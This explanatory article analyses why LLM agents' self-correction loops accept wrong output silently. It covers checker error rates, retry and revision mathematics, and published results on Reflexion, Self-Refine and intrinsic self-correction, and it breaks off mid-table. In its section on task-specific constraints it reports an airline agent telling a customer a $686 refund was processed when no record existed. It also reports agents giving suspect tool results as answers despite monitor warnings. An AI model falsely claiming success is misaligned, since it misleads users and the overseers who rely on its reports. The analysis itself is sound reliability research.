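# Why self-correction loops in language model agents fail silently on task-specific constraints

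## What is a self-correction loop, and when is its failure silent?

A language model agent is a large language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Many agents check their own work before handing it over, usually in a self-correction loop. The agent produces an output, such as an essay, a database query or a flight booking, then revises whatever fails a check, and repeats this until the output passes or the loop reaches a limit.

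Such loops catch mistakes, but they also add a risk that a single unchecked answer does not have. When the check misses an error, the loop approves the wrong output and nobody is alerted.

### The four steps

The language model produces a first attempt, and then either a critic or an external validator checks it. A critic is another call to a language model, often the same model with a different prompt, that judges the output and may describe what is wrong with it. An external validator checks the output without relying on the model's judgement. Examples are test runs, database queries, and checks against a schema, which is a formal description of the fields a file must have and the values those fields may take.

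To revise, the model receives its earlier attempt along with the critic's remarks or the validator's error messages. The harness, the ordinary program that calls the model and runs its tools, normally controls when the loop stops. It checks the verdict, counts the rounds, and either returns the output or starts another round.

Nothing in the stop step examines the work itself, so the check's two possible errors have very unequal consequences. A false rejection, where the check fails correct output, costs a round, and the next round may repair the damage. A false acceptance, where the check passes wrong output, ends the loop. (Some papers call a false acceptance a false positive and a false rejection a false negative.)

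### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two designs from 2023 made the loop standard. One of them, Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023), uses a single model to write an answer, give feedback on it, and revise it using that feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, or when the feedback indicates that nothing needs changing. The method requires no extra training, and it beat single answers from the same models by 5 to 40 percentage points. It relies on the generation-verification gap, the amount by which a model is better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one. Where that gap is close to zero, there is little reason to expect the feedback to help.

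*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) loops over whole attempts at a task, using three components and a memory. An Actor, which is a language model, attempts the task, and an Evaluator scores the attempt. After a failing score, a Self-Reflection model reads the attempt and the score and adds a short note on what went wrong to the memory, which usually holds one to three notes. The Actor then tries again with the notes in its prompt. The loop runs until the Evaluator scores an attempt as correct.

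The loop therefore depends heavily on its Evaluator, and Shinn and colleagues used several. For questions about Wikipedia articles, the Evaluator compared the agent's answer with the correct one, which a deployed agent rarely has. For household tasks in a text-based simulator, a hand-written rule marked an attempt as stuck if the agent had taken more than 30 actions, or had repeated one action and received the same response for more than three cycles. They also tried a language model as judge on those tasks. For programming, the model wrote up to six unit tests and the harness ran them.

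The programming case is a hybrid because the verdict comes from executing code, but the model decides what the tests demand. It can therefore build the same misreading of the problem into both the solution and the tests. Shinn and colleagues measured how often this Evaluator let wrong programs through. Among Python solutions that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, both sets of short programming problems. Reflexion scored higher than plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, 91.0% to 80.1%, but lower on MBPP, 77.1% to 80.1%. They also tried Reflexion without the tests. On the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60%, full Reflexion 68%, and Reflexion without tests 52%. The drop from 60% to 52% is only four problems and may be noise, but there is no sign of a gain from reflecting without tests.

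Later summaries often omit the Evaluator. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) credits the 91% to "verbal self-reflection alone", although the agent ran unit tests in every round. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes the method as "just a text file of self-critiques". Someone who builds an agent from such a description will build only a critic and expect it to achieve a result that depended on running code.

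The general pattern still spread quickly. In a March 2024 letter in The Batch (2024), an AI newsletter, Andrew Ng listed reflection among four design patterns for agents and called it relatively quick to implement.

### Intrinsic self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), published the same year as the two designs, introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a loop in which the model checks its work using only its own judgement. The paper contrasted this with feedback from humans, other models, or tools. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), likewise treats correction from a model's inherent capabilities and correction with external information as separate research questions. Tayal and colleagues also distinguish self-critique from externally grounded critique, which suggests that their sentence about Reflexion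 is a summarizing error rather than a disagreement.

Self-Refine in its basic form is intrinsic, but its contemporary CRITIC uses external feedback. According to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), CRITIC requires validation with a tool, such as a code interpreter or a search engine, before it accepts a revision. A second language model used as a reviewer falls somewhere in between. In the 2023 paper's terms, its feedback would be external because it comes from another model. But it is still a language model judging whether something looks right, and it can be wrong for the same sorts of reasons, so it belongs with the critics rather than the external validators.

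Kraishan (2026) remarks in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that Reflexion and Self-Refine both assume the problem has already been identified. This is accurate for Reflexion's note-writing step, which starts only after the Evaluator reports a failure. It is a little less accurate for Self-Refine, where the feedback prompt is supposed to find the problem. In both designs, the quality of the revision is limited by how well the earlier step detects problems.

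### Task-specific constraints

Some requirements follow from general knowledge, such as that a Python program should parse or that a total should be correct. A task-specific constraint comes instead from the particular task, system or user. For example, a model may have read millions of configuration files without learning what one company forbids in its own.

A task-specific constraint may require a change in the world. For example, if a customer asks an airline's agent to amend a booking and refund the difference, the task is complete only when the airline's records show both. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an agent that told the customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database had no record of it. This is a false success, a claim to have completed a task when the state of the environment shows otherwise. The message contained no visible error, so rereading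 it would not have revealed the missing refund.

Other constraints govern the process. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) includes a block-moving task in which no stack may ever exceed one block once the agent has started. An agent can break that rule along the way and still finish with every block in the right place, so a check needs the record of moves. In office work, process constraints are more often prerequisites. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) represents a user's brief as a set of steps, some of which require others. A gate between the agent and its bookings refuses any step whose prerequisites are unfinished.

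The remaining constraints are rules on the output, such as a maximum length, a forbidden phrase, or a required relation between two numbers. These should be the easiest to check, because checking them requires only the output and the rule, as long as the rule is in the prompt. But a critic's approval can also be most misleading for these constraints.

### A deployment configuration that breaks two house rules

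Ramavat's tutorial on the programming site freeCodeCamp, *What to Do When Reflection Won't Fix Your AI Agent's Output*, describes an agent that writes deployment configurations, the files that specify how a hosting platform should run a service. The schema and the two house rules below are Ramavat's, but the specific values are illustrative.

```json
{
  "service_name": "checkout",
  "replicas": 8,
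  "resources": {"cpu_limit": 0.5, "memory_limit_mb": 512},
  "health_check": {
    "path": "/health",
    "timeout_seconds": 10,
    "interval_seconds": 10
  }
}
```

The platform will run eight identical copies of the service, called replicas, and let each use up to half a processor core. Every ten seconds it will send each replica a request to check that it is still working, and wait up to ten seconds for a reply.

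This configuration is valid JSON, the standard text format for such files. It also satisfies the schema, which allows 1 to 20 replicas, a CPU limit from 0.1 to 8, a timeout of at least 1 second and an interval of at least 5. But it breaks the company's two further rules, which require a CPU limit of at least 1.0 for any service with more than 5 replicas and a timeout shorter than the interval.

Suppose the prompt states both rules and the critic receives the prompt along with the file. (In the tutorial's printed code, only the validator contains the rules, and the model first receives them in an error message.) The critic might approve the file on the grounds that all required fields are present, the types are correct, half a core and 512 megabytes are reasonable for a small service, and a ten-second timeout is acceptable. Each remark is defensible, but none relates the replicas to the CPU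 limit or the timeout to the interval, and those are the pairs the house rules cover. The harness then stops, and the file goes to production.

A validator for the two rules takes ten lines of Python:

```python
def check_house_rules(config):
    errors = []
    replicas = config["replicas"]
    cpu = config["resources"]["cpu_limit"]
    health = config["health_check"]
    if replicas > 5 and cpu < 1.0:
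        errors.append("replicas > 5 requires cpu_limit >= 1.0")
    if health["timeout_seconds"] >= health["interval_seconds"]:
        errors.append("timeout_seconds must be < interval_seconds")
    return errors
```

On this configuration the function returns both messages. The harness passes them to the model, which has to raise one number and lower another. The function is a sound validator for the two rules, meaning that it never accepts output that violates them. It doesn't check anything else, so if the user had asked for a configuration file for the payments service and received this one for checkout, with the two numbers corrected, the function would have accepted it.

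Ramavat, an engineer, recalls that agents of this sort got about a third of their output wrong, and that adding a reflection step reduced this to one in six. No sample or log supports these figures, so they aren't reliable enough to use in calculations. They are less telling than Ramavat's complaint that the reflection step had approved the remaining errors, which surfaced only when something broke in production.

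### Silent and loud failure

A self-correction loop fails silently when it accepts wrong output and passes it on as correct, and loudly when it reports the failure through an error, a refusal or a request for help. Laprie's classification of computer failures, which predates language model agents, makes a similar distinction between signaled and unsignaled failures. The older term "fail-silent" means nearly the opposite of silent failure, since a fail-silent system delivers either correct service or none.

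Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, give a definition precise enough to count with. Their agents write code that builds mechanical parts from a written specification, and a geometry program then measures each part. For every attempt they record whether the part is a valid solid that renders (*v*), whether the agent reported that it was done (*d*), and whether the part passed every check against the specification (*pass*). The silent-failure rate is then

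Pr[ *v* ∧ *d* ∧ ¬*pass* ]

or in words, the share of attempts where the part looks fine, the agent calls it finished, and at least one requirement is unmet. Code that crashes does not count, because the crash is itself a report. Nor does a wrong part that the agent declined to call finished. The deployment configuration fits the definition if valid JSON stands in for the valid solid and the critic's approval for the agent's claim.

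An agent's silent-failure rate can fall even when its work doesn't improve. Rodrigues and colleagues found that when the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 made a part in a single unchecked attempt, it met the specification 46% of the time and failed silently 21% of the time. When the same model acted as planner, coder and checker in turn, and the checker received the part's measurements, it met the specification 41% of the time and never failed silently. The agent was no better at making parts, but whenever a part was wrong, either it did not render or the agent did not claim to have finished it. With 39 attempts in each arm, the five-point drop in success could easily be due to chance. The drop in silent failures is much less likely to be, and it matters more to someone deciding whether to use a part without checking it.

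A loop can fail silently even when its check works, because the stop step can ignore the check's result. The loop printed in the freeCodeCamp tutorial allows three attempts and then moves to "done" whether or not errors remain. The tutorial's text advises rejecting the output or calling a human at that point, and the error list remains in the program's state. But if the third attempt still has errors, a caller that reads only the configuration receives a broken file and doesn't learn that the validator rejected every attempt.

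Agents can also fail to act on warnings they receive. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied tools that return a response that looks successful but does not answer the request, such as a sample count other than the one the agent asked for. When a monitor attached a warning to the suspect result, agents still reported the number as their answer in 64.4% of runs. Many of them mentioned the warning or stated lower confidence, so not all of these failures were completely silent. Part of the cause was that the agents defaulted to giving a number. A short addition to the prompt, allowing the answer "cannot be determined", cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%.

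## How do a checker's errors decide what a loop lets through?

Even if a harness acts on every verdict and reports every final rejection, wrong work still gets through when the checker accepts it by mistake. How much gets through depends on how often the model is right to begin with, how often the checker accepts wrong work, and how often it rejects correct work.

### Wrong outputs among the accepted ones

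Let *p* be the share of outputs that are correct before any check. Let *a* be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that the check passes, and *r* the false rejection rate, the share of correct outputs that it fails. As an illustration, take a model that is right 60% of the time and a critic that passes half of the wrong outputs and fails a tenth of the correct ones, so that *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1. Out of 100 outputs:

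| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 54 | 6 |
| Wrong output | 20 | 20 |

If the harness stops after this one pass, 20% of tasks end in silent failure and 26% in loud failure. The loud failures include six correct outputs, but someone finds out about all 26.

A user who receives only accepted outputs gets 74 of them, and 20 of those are wrong, or 27%. In general, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

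(1 − *p*) × *a* / [ (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × (1 − *r*) ]

with the wrong outputs that pass on top, and everything that passes underneath.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) expresses the same relation in odds, which makes the check's effect easier to see. Before the check, the odds that an output is correct are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Acceptance multiplies them by (1 − *r*)/*a*, here 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, giving 2.7, which is the same 73% correct and 27% wrong. A critic that passes 90% of correct outputs and 90% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 1, so its approval carries no information about whether an output is correct.

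The share of accepted outputs that are wrong also depends heavily on *p*, the probability that the model is right. With the same critic, that share is 6% if the model is right 90% of the time and 69% if it is right 20% of the time. A team that tests its critic on requirements the model usually meets will therefore greatly overestimate how reliable accepted outputs are on a house rule the model usually breaks, even if the critic is equally accurate on both.

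### What retrying changes

Most harnesses don't stop at the first rejection. Suppose the harness throws the rejected output away and asks for a fresh one, and that every attempt has the same chances as the first, whatever happened before. Each attempt then ends in a correct acceptance with probability 0.54, a false acceptance with probability 0.20, or a rejection with probability 0.26. For a wrong output to get through on the third attempt, say, the critic must reject twice and then err. Adding up all the attempts on which this could happen, the probability of a silent failure is

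0.20 × (1 + 0.26 + 0.26² + …) = 0.20 / (1 − 0.26) = 0.27

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the general version by the same geometric sum. The effect of the limit on attempts looks like this:

| Attempts allowed | Correct and accepted | Silent failure | Loud failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 25.2% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 27.0% | 0.1% |
| Unlimited | 73.0% | 27.0% | 0% |

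Retrying turns 19 of the 26 points of loud failure into correct outputs and the other 7 into silent failures. An accepted output is exactly as likely to be wrong as it was after a single pass, but more outputs are accepted and no rejections remain to signal a problem. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for loops with any limit on attempts. As long as the generator and the check stay the same, a higher limit makes the loop less likely to run out of attempts but doesn't make its accepted outputs more reliable.

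Whether retrying is worthwhile depends on how much harm a silent failure does. If a correct output is worth 1 and a loud failure 0, retrying is worthwhile when the harm from a silent failure is less than 2.7, the odds from Aksu's calculation. The harm is probably below that threshold for a draft email that someone will read before sending, but it may well be above it for a refund or a production configuration.

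The odds are worse for an agent that builds each step on the last. If it takes ten steps, each with its own check of this quality and unlimited retries, the chance that every accepted step is correct is 0.73^10, or about 4%. Liu and colleagues calculate that to guarantee a 95% chance of ten correct steps, fewer than about 0.5% of the accepted results at each step may be wrong. This is a worst-case requirement, and an agent that repairs its earlier mistakes can manage with less accurate checking. Liu and colleagues' experiments used a different procedure from the one in the proof, so they don't test the guarantee directly.

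### A constraint the model never meets

In the example so far, a retry has at least a 60% chance of producing correct work. For some task-specific constraints, the chance is close to zero because the prompt may omit the rule or the model may misread it the same way every time. Then *p* = 0, and any work the checker accepts is incorrect.

Suppose every attempt violates the constraint and the critic passes each one half the time. The loop accepts a faulty output on the first attempt in 50% of cases, within two attempts in 75%, and within five in 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). Only the remaining 3% of cases fail visibly. The retries can't fix the problem and only give the critic more chances to miss it. Similarly, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that drawing more samples reduces random error but may not reduce an error that all the samples share.

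With a sound validator, *a* = 0 for the constraints it covers. If the agent violates one of them on every attempt, the validator rejects every attempt, and the failure is visible as long as the harness reports it. The loop in the freeCodeCamp tutorial doesn't report this clearly. Rejection doesn't produce a correct output, but somebody who sees the report knows that the agent can't do the task as it stands and can look at the prompt.

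### When attempts and verdicts are not independent

The retry table is based on the assumption that a rejection doesn't change the odds that the next attempt is correct. It usually does, because tasks differ in difficulty and the hard ones are more likely to need a retry. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the consequences in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write many solutions to each HumanEval problem, checked them with the problem's ordinary unit tests, and used a much larger hidden set of tests to find out which passing solutions were correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted them all to whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

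The more attempts a solution had taken, the more likely it was to be a false acceptance. Easy problems left the loop early with correct solutions, leaving the problems on which the model mostly wrote wrong programs.

Stroebl and colleagues also built a small model of this with easy and hard tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, they put 58% of the tasks in the easy group, where an attempt is correct 87% of the time, and the rest in the hard group, where the figure is 13%. The tests pass all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. With these values, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, as are 42% of those accepted on the second and 58% of those accepted on the third. With unlimited retries, 28% of tasks end in silent failure. Putting the averages for all tasks into the formula for accepted outputs would give 16%.

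This also makes long runs of retries harder to justify. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a false acceptance did four times as much harm as a correct solution did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they treated computation as free. When they assumed enough harm, the best number was zero, meaning that it was better not to use the model at all. False acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

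Extra computation can also be used to check the same output several times. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from drawing new outputs because repeated checks can make acceptance more reliable if their errors are independent. In the example with *p* = 0.6, suppose the harness accepts an output only if it passes five independent critic calls. Each pass multiplies the odds that the output is correct, initially 1.5, by 1.8. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong falls from 27% with one check to about 3% with five. However, 41% of correct outputs now fail at least one check, so the loop needs more attempts.

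But five calls to the same critic are unlikely to be independent, because a critic that misses an error once will tend to miss it again. In the extreme case, where all five verdicts always agree, the four extra calls don't reduce the share of wrong outputs, which stays at 27%.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how many errors get through repeated checks whose verdicts are partially correlated. In Han's main example, half the outputs are correct to begin with, the check passes all correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and two verdicts on the same wrong output have a correlation of 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, 0.24% of the outputs accepted after five checks would be wrong. With the correlation, 4.7% are wrong, about twenty times as many. The fifth check adds little because the errors that survive the first four are mostly ones the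 check is bad at catching. If the check never catches some errors, repeating it will not remove them.

Repeating a check can even do harm if the check also tends to reject certain kinds of correct work. Han gives a case where correct outputs pass a single check more than twice as often as wrong ones, but after enough checks nearly everything that survives is wrong. Han calculated this from assumed values and did not measure a real critic, but anyone with two verdicts on each of a set of known errors can estimate the correlation.

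Correlation between the critic's verdicts can also work in the user's favour, because retrying is then less likely to get the same mistake accepted. If the model never meets the constraint and the critic misses half of the violations, a loop with independent verdicts accepts a violation in 97% of cases after five attempts. Han's model with a correlation of 0.3 puts the figure at 85%. If the critic always catches the violation in half of the cases and never catches it in the other half, the figure is 50% however often the loop retries.

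### Revising instead of starting again

Loops such as Self-Refine revise a rejected output instead of discarding it, so a false rejection can do lasting damage because the model may introduce errors into correct work.

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, a study of a commercial agent that works as a business analyst, gives a formula for one round of checking and revision. It uses four rates:

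- *c*, the catch rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags (1 − *a* in the earlier notation).
- *m*, the fix rate, is the share of those flagged errors that the revision mends.
- *f*, the false-alarm rate, is the share of correct outputs that the check flags (the same as *r*).
- *b*, the breakage rate, is the share of those false alarms in which the revision spoils the output.

If *p* is the share of correct outputs before the round, the share afterwards is

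*p*′ = *p* × (1 − *f* × *b*) + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *m*

The first term counts the correct outputs that survive and the second the wrong ones that the round repairs. The round is a gain only if it repairs more than it breaks:

(1 − *p*) × *c* × *m* > *p* × *f* × *b*

On spreadsheet tasks, Dastidar measured a catch rate of about 0.20 and a fix rate of about 0.75, and saw no false alarms, so the loop could only help. Suppose a less careful check has the same catch and fix rates but also flags 20% of correct outputs, and revision breaks half of those. If the model starts with 80 correct outputs out of 100, the check flags 16 of them and revision breaks 8. The check also catches 4 of the 20 wrong outputs, and revision fixes 3. Accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75 in one round.

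Further rounds make it worse, down to a limit. *MarkovScale* (2026) treats repeated revision as a two-state Markov chain, a process in which each output is either correct or wrong and its chances in the next round depend only on which of the two it is now. Here a correct output becomes wrong with probability *fb* = 0.10 and a wrong one becomes correct with probability *cm* = 0.15. Accuracy stops changing when the two flows are equal. Writing *p*\* for that level,

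*p*\* × *fb* = (1 − *p*\*) × *cm*

*p*\* = *cm* / (*cm* + *fb*) = 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60

Each round multiplies the distance to this level by 1 − *cm* − *fb*, or 0.75, so accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75, 0.71, 0.68 and on towards 0.60. A model that started at 0.40 would rise towards the same 0.60. The condition for a gain is therefore that the model starts below this level.

*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) gives a weaker condition: if a round is more likely to fix a wrong answer than to spoil a correct one, enough rounds will lead to a majority of correct answers. That holds in this example, since 0.15 is more than 0.10 and 60% is a majority. The paper is concerned with hard problems, where few first answers are correct and 60% would be a great improvement. But a model that began at 80% would end up with a quarter fewer correct answers.

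The limit of 0.60 applies to a loop that rechecks every output in every round, including those it has already passed. A loop that stops at the first acceptance lowers accuracy less, because it accepts most correct outputs in the first round. With the same four rates and no limit on rounds, it ends with 75% of outputs correct, compared with 80% without the loop. The checker has accepted all of the 25% that are wrong.

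Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gives the rule of thumb that a loop breaks even when the chance of correcting a wrong output is *p*/(1 − *p*) times the chance of corrupting a correct one, where *p* is the accuracy before revision. At an accuracy of 0.75 the multiplier is 3, and at 0.95 it is 19. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same base-rate effect. A loop that helped a weak model can therefore harm a stronger one even if both rates stay the same, because more of the stronger model's outputs are correct and open to corruption.

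The rates also change when a developer changes the set-up. Reitich had two small models solve 500 arithmetic problems, then gave each the other's worked solutions and had it try the problems again. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 correct ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Mistral, given Llama's solutions, corrected 263 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 correct ones, and its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. Neither case is a self-correction loop, but corrected and spoiled answers are counted the same way. These results are a good reason to record what happened to each answer, since a change in overall accuracy doesn't show how many correct answers a step spoiled.

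*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports this kind of loss in an actual loop. The models often failed to recognise when their responses were correct, and over several iterations they broke more answers than they fixed.

### How well the chain fits measured accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same mathematics and compared it with the behaviour of real models. They call the probability that a correct answer survives a round the Confidence Level (CL), and the probability that a round corrects a wrong answer the Critique Score (CS). In the example above these would be 0.90 and 0.15. Accuracy after *t* rounds is then

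Acc(*t*) = Upp − (CL − CS)ᵗ × (Upp − Acc(0)), where Upp = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Upp is the limit, and with the example's values it is again 0.60.

They asked models the same question again for five rounds, with the previous answer in the prompt, and tracked accuracy. They calculated CL and CS from a single round and used them to predict the whole accuracy curve. The study covered eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight datasets, but they ran only some of the 64 combinations because of the expense. They report that the predicted curves fit the measured ones well, and that accuracy approached the limit without passing it. When they set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy to different values from 0% to 100%, its accuracy converged on the same final value.

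The theory also accounts for the known problem that asking a model "Are you sure?" can make it less accurate. The question lowers CL because the model abandons correct answers. With this prompt, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell each round towards a limit below its starting point, as the formula predicts.

This is decent support for the chain as a description, but weaker than the word "theory" may suggest. Yang and colleagues show the fit in plots but report no numerical error, so it is hard to tell how close the fit is. The first round is also a poor test, because CL and CS come from a single round of correction and the formula for that round does little more than restate the measurements. The four later rounds are the real test, but little changes in them for models that converge quickly.

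The set-up also made a good fit more likely. The formula needs CL and CS to stay the same from round to round, and they were nearly constant for Llama 3 8B, but the model saw only its latest answer in each round. If an agent keeps its earlier attempts and the critic's remarks in the prompt, the extra context could help or hurt, and its rates could drift. All the main tests also used intrinsic self-correction.

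The limit on accuracy depends on the model, prompt and set of tasks, and intrinsic self-correction helps where that limit is above the starting accuracy. Yang and colleagues therefore go further than their formula supports when they write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction" because no number of rounds can take accuracy past the limit. When they simulated a perfect verifier by protecting every correct answer from revision, CL became 1 and accuracy rose toward 100%. Part of that result is true by construction, but it shows how much changing correct answers to wrong ones lowers the ceiling.

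## What happens when a model has only its own judgement to check by?

Several early experiments on self-correction used the known answers to decide when the loop should stop. This protected the model's correct answers from revision, much as the perfect verifier did in Yang and colleagues' simulation. When *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* removed that signal, the gains from self-correction disappeared.

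### Correct answers as a stopping signal

The 2023 paper used three question sets on which earlier work had reported large gains: GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (the Wikipedia questions from the Reflexion experiments). The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in the prompt, for at most two rounds. In one version the loop ended as soon as an answer matched the correct one, while in the other the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

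| Model and questions | First answer | After two rounds, model decides | Loop stops at the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

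Every score rose with the signal, which a deployed agent rarely has, and fell without it.

On multiple-choice questions, the signal can raise accuracy even if the model doesn't review its work. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so a model that picked an untried option at random whenever its answer didn't match would fix half of its wrong answers in two rounds. GPT-3.5 would go from 75.8% to 87.9% this way, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its work. GPT-4 would go from 82% to 91%, above the 85.5% it reached by reviewing.

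Without the signal, the drop in accuracy after review depended on the model. Llama 2 70B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 36.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell only from 91.5% to 90.0%. With a different review prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. It is fairer to conclude that review had no effect on GPT-4 Turbo than that it did harm.

GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. It changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. On CommonSenseQA it changed its answer more often, probably because the wrong options tend to look relevant and asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of them.

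The paper also objected to the prompts in earlier work. Self-Refine had reported a large gain on CommonGen-Hard, a task in which the model must write text that uses a given list of concepts, but its review prompt described the task more fully than its first prompt did. In a rerun with the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the researchers put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%. The original gain had come largely from the review prompt supplying requirements that the first prompt left out. The same thing can happen with a house rule when the model first receives it in an error message, as in the freeCodeCamp tutorial.

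A third objection was that the extra computation used for critique could be better used to generate independent answers. Letting three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers raised its GSM8K score from 76.7% to 83.0% after two rounds, using nine responses per problem. Self-consistency, which takes the most common of nine independent answers, reached 88.2% without any critique.

### Finding an error and fixing it

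A revision may fail because the model didn't notice the error or because it couldn't repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 worked solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of objects as they change places. For four of the five kinds, at least three people with no special expertise marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. In one solution, the word "hypochlorite" disappears from a list of four words at the fourth step, which a person can spot by counting.

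Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. The best overall result was 52.9%, from GPT-4 judging each step separately. When GPT-4 reasoned in writing about each step, it was right about 91% of the answers on the tracking puzzles but only 10% on logical deduction. Judging steps one by one also made the models more likely to report mistakes in solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because each call has some chance of reporting a mistake, so more calls produce more false reports.

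Naming the exact step is harder than accepting or rejecting a whole answer, so they also converted the results into verdicts on the final answers and scored these with a weighted F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms. Because most of the answers were wrong, labelling every one of them wrong would score 78. GPT-4, judging step by step, scored between 76 and 86 depending on the puzzle, at most 8 points above that, so its verdicts probably carried little useful signal.

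The models were much better at repairing mistakes than at finding them, so the catch rate limited self-correction more than the fix rate did. When the researchers told a model where the first mistake was and had it go back to that point, accuracy rose on all five kinds of puzzle, and few answers that were already correct became wrong.

However, giving the model a mistake's location also tells it that a mistake exists, which protects sound solutions from revision, much as the stopping signal did. Four of the five models were also reviewing another model's work. PaLM 2, the only one reviewing its own, scored no more than about 25% overall.

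### GPT-4 on puzzles and plans

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, measured both a loop's results and the errors of its checker. They chose tasks with explicit rules that a short program can check, which makes them closer to task-specific constraints than trivia questions are:

- Game of 24 gives four numbers to combine by arithmetic into 24.
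- Graph colouring asks for a colour for each point in a network, so that no two connected points share one.
- Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised, so that an action called "succumb" may require a condition called "pain".

GPT-4 attempted 100 instances of each. In the self-critique loop, it wrote a solution and judged it in a separate call. If it found fault, it tried again with all earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a sound validator judged the solutions instead. It reported only that the solution was wrong, identified the first error, or listed all the errors. In the resampling runs, the validator gave no feedback, and GPT-4 received the original prompt again until a solution passed or the attempts ran out.

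| Share solved | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound validator, "wrong" only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound validator, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound validator, all errors | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Resampling, 15 attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
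| Resampling, 25 attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

Self-critique worsened results in three domains and improved them in Blocksworld. The sound validator improved results in all four, and a harness could report every remaining failure.

Extra attempts barely helped without a validator. Taking the most common of 15 answers gave 6%, 14%, 42% and 4%, about the same as a single answer. With a validator to pick out the correct solutions, plain resampling did roughly as well as detailed feedback in most domains and used far less text because the prompt didn't grow.

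Stechly and colleagues conclude from this that the content of feedback matters little, and report very little difference between its three levels. That fairly describes three of the domains, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, and none of the resampling they tried came close to that. GPT-4 was also best at Blocksworld to begin with, so perhaps feedback helps only once the model can use it.

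### Rejecting nearly everything

The checker's error rates explain much of the pattern. The last column of the table below applies the previous section's formula for accepted outputs, using the single-answer score as the share of outputs that are correct before checking.

| | False acceptance | False rejection | Accepted answers that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 71% |
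| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | 89% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 25% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 81% |

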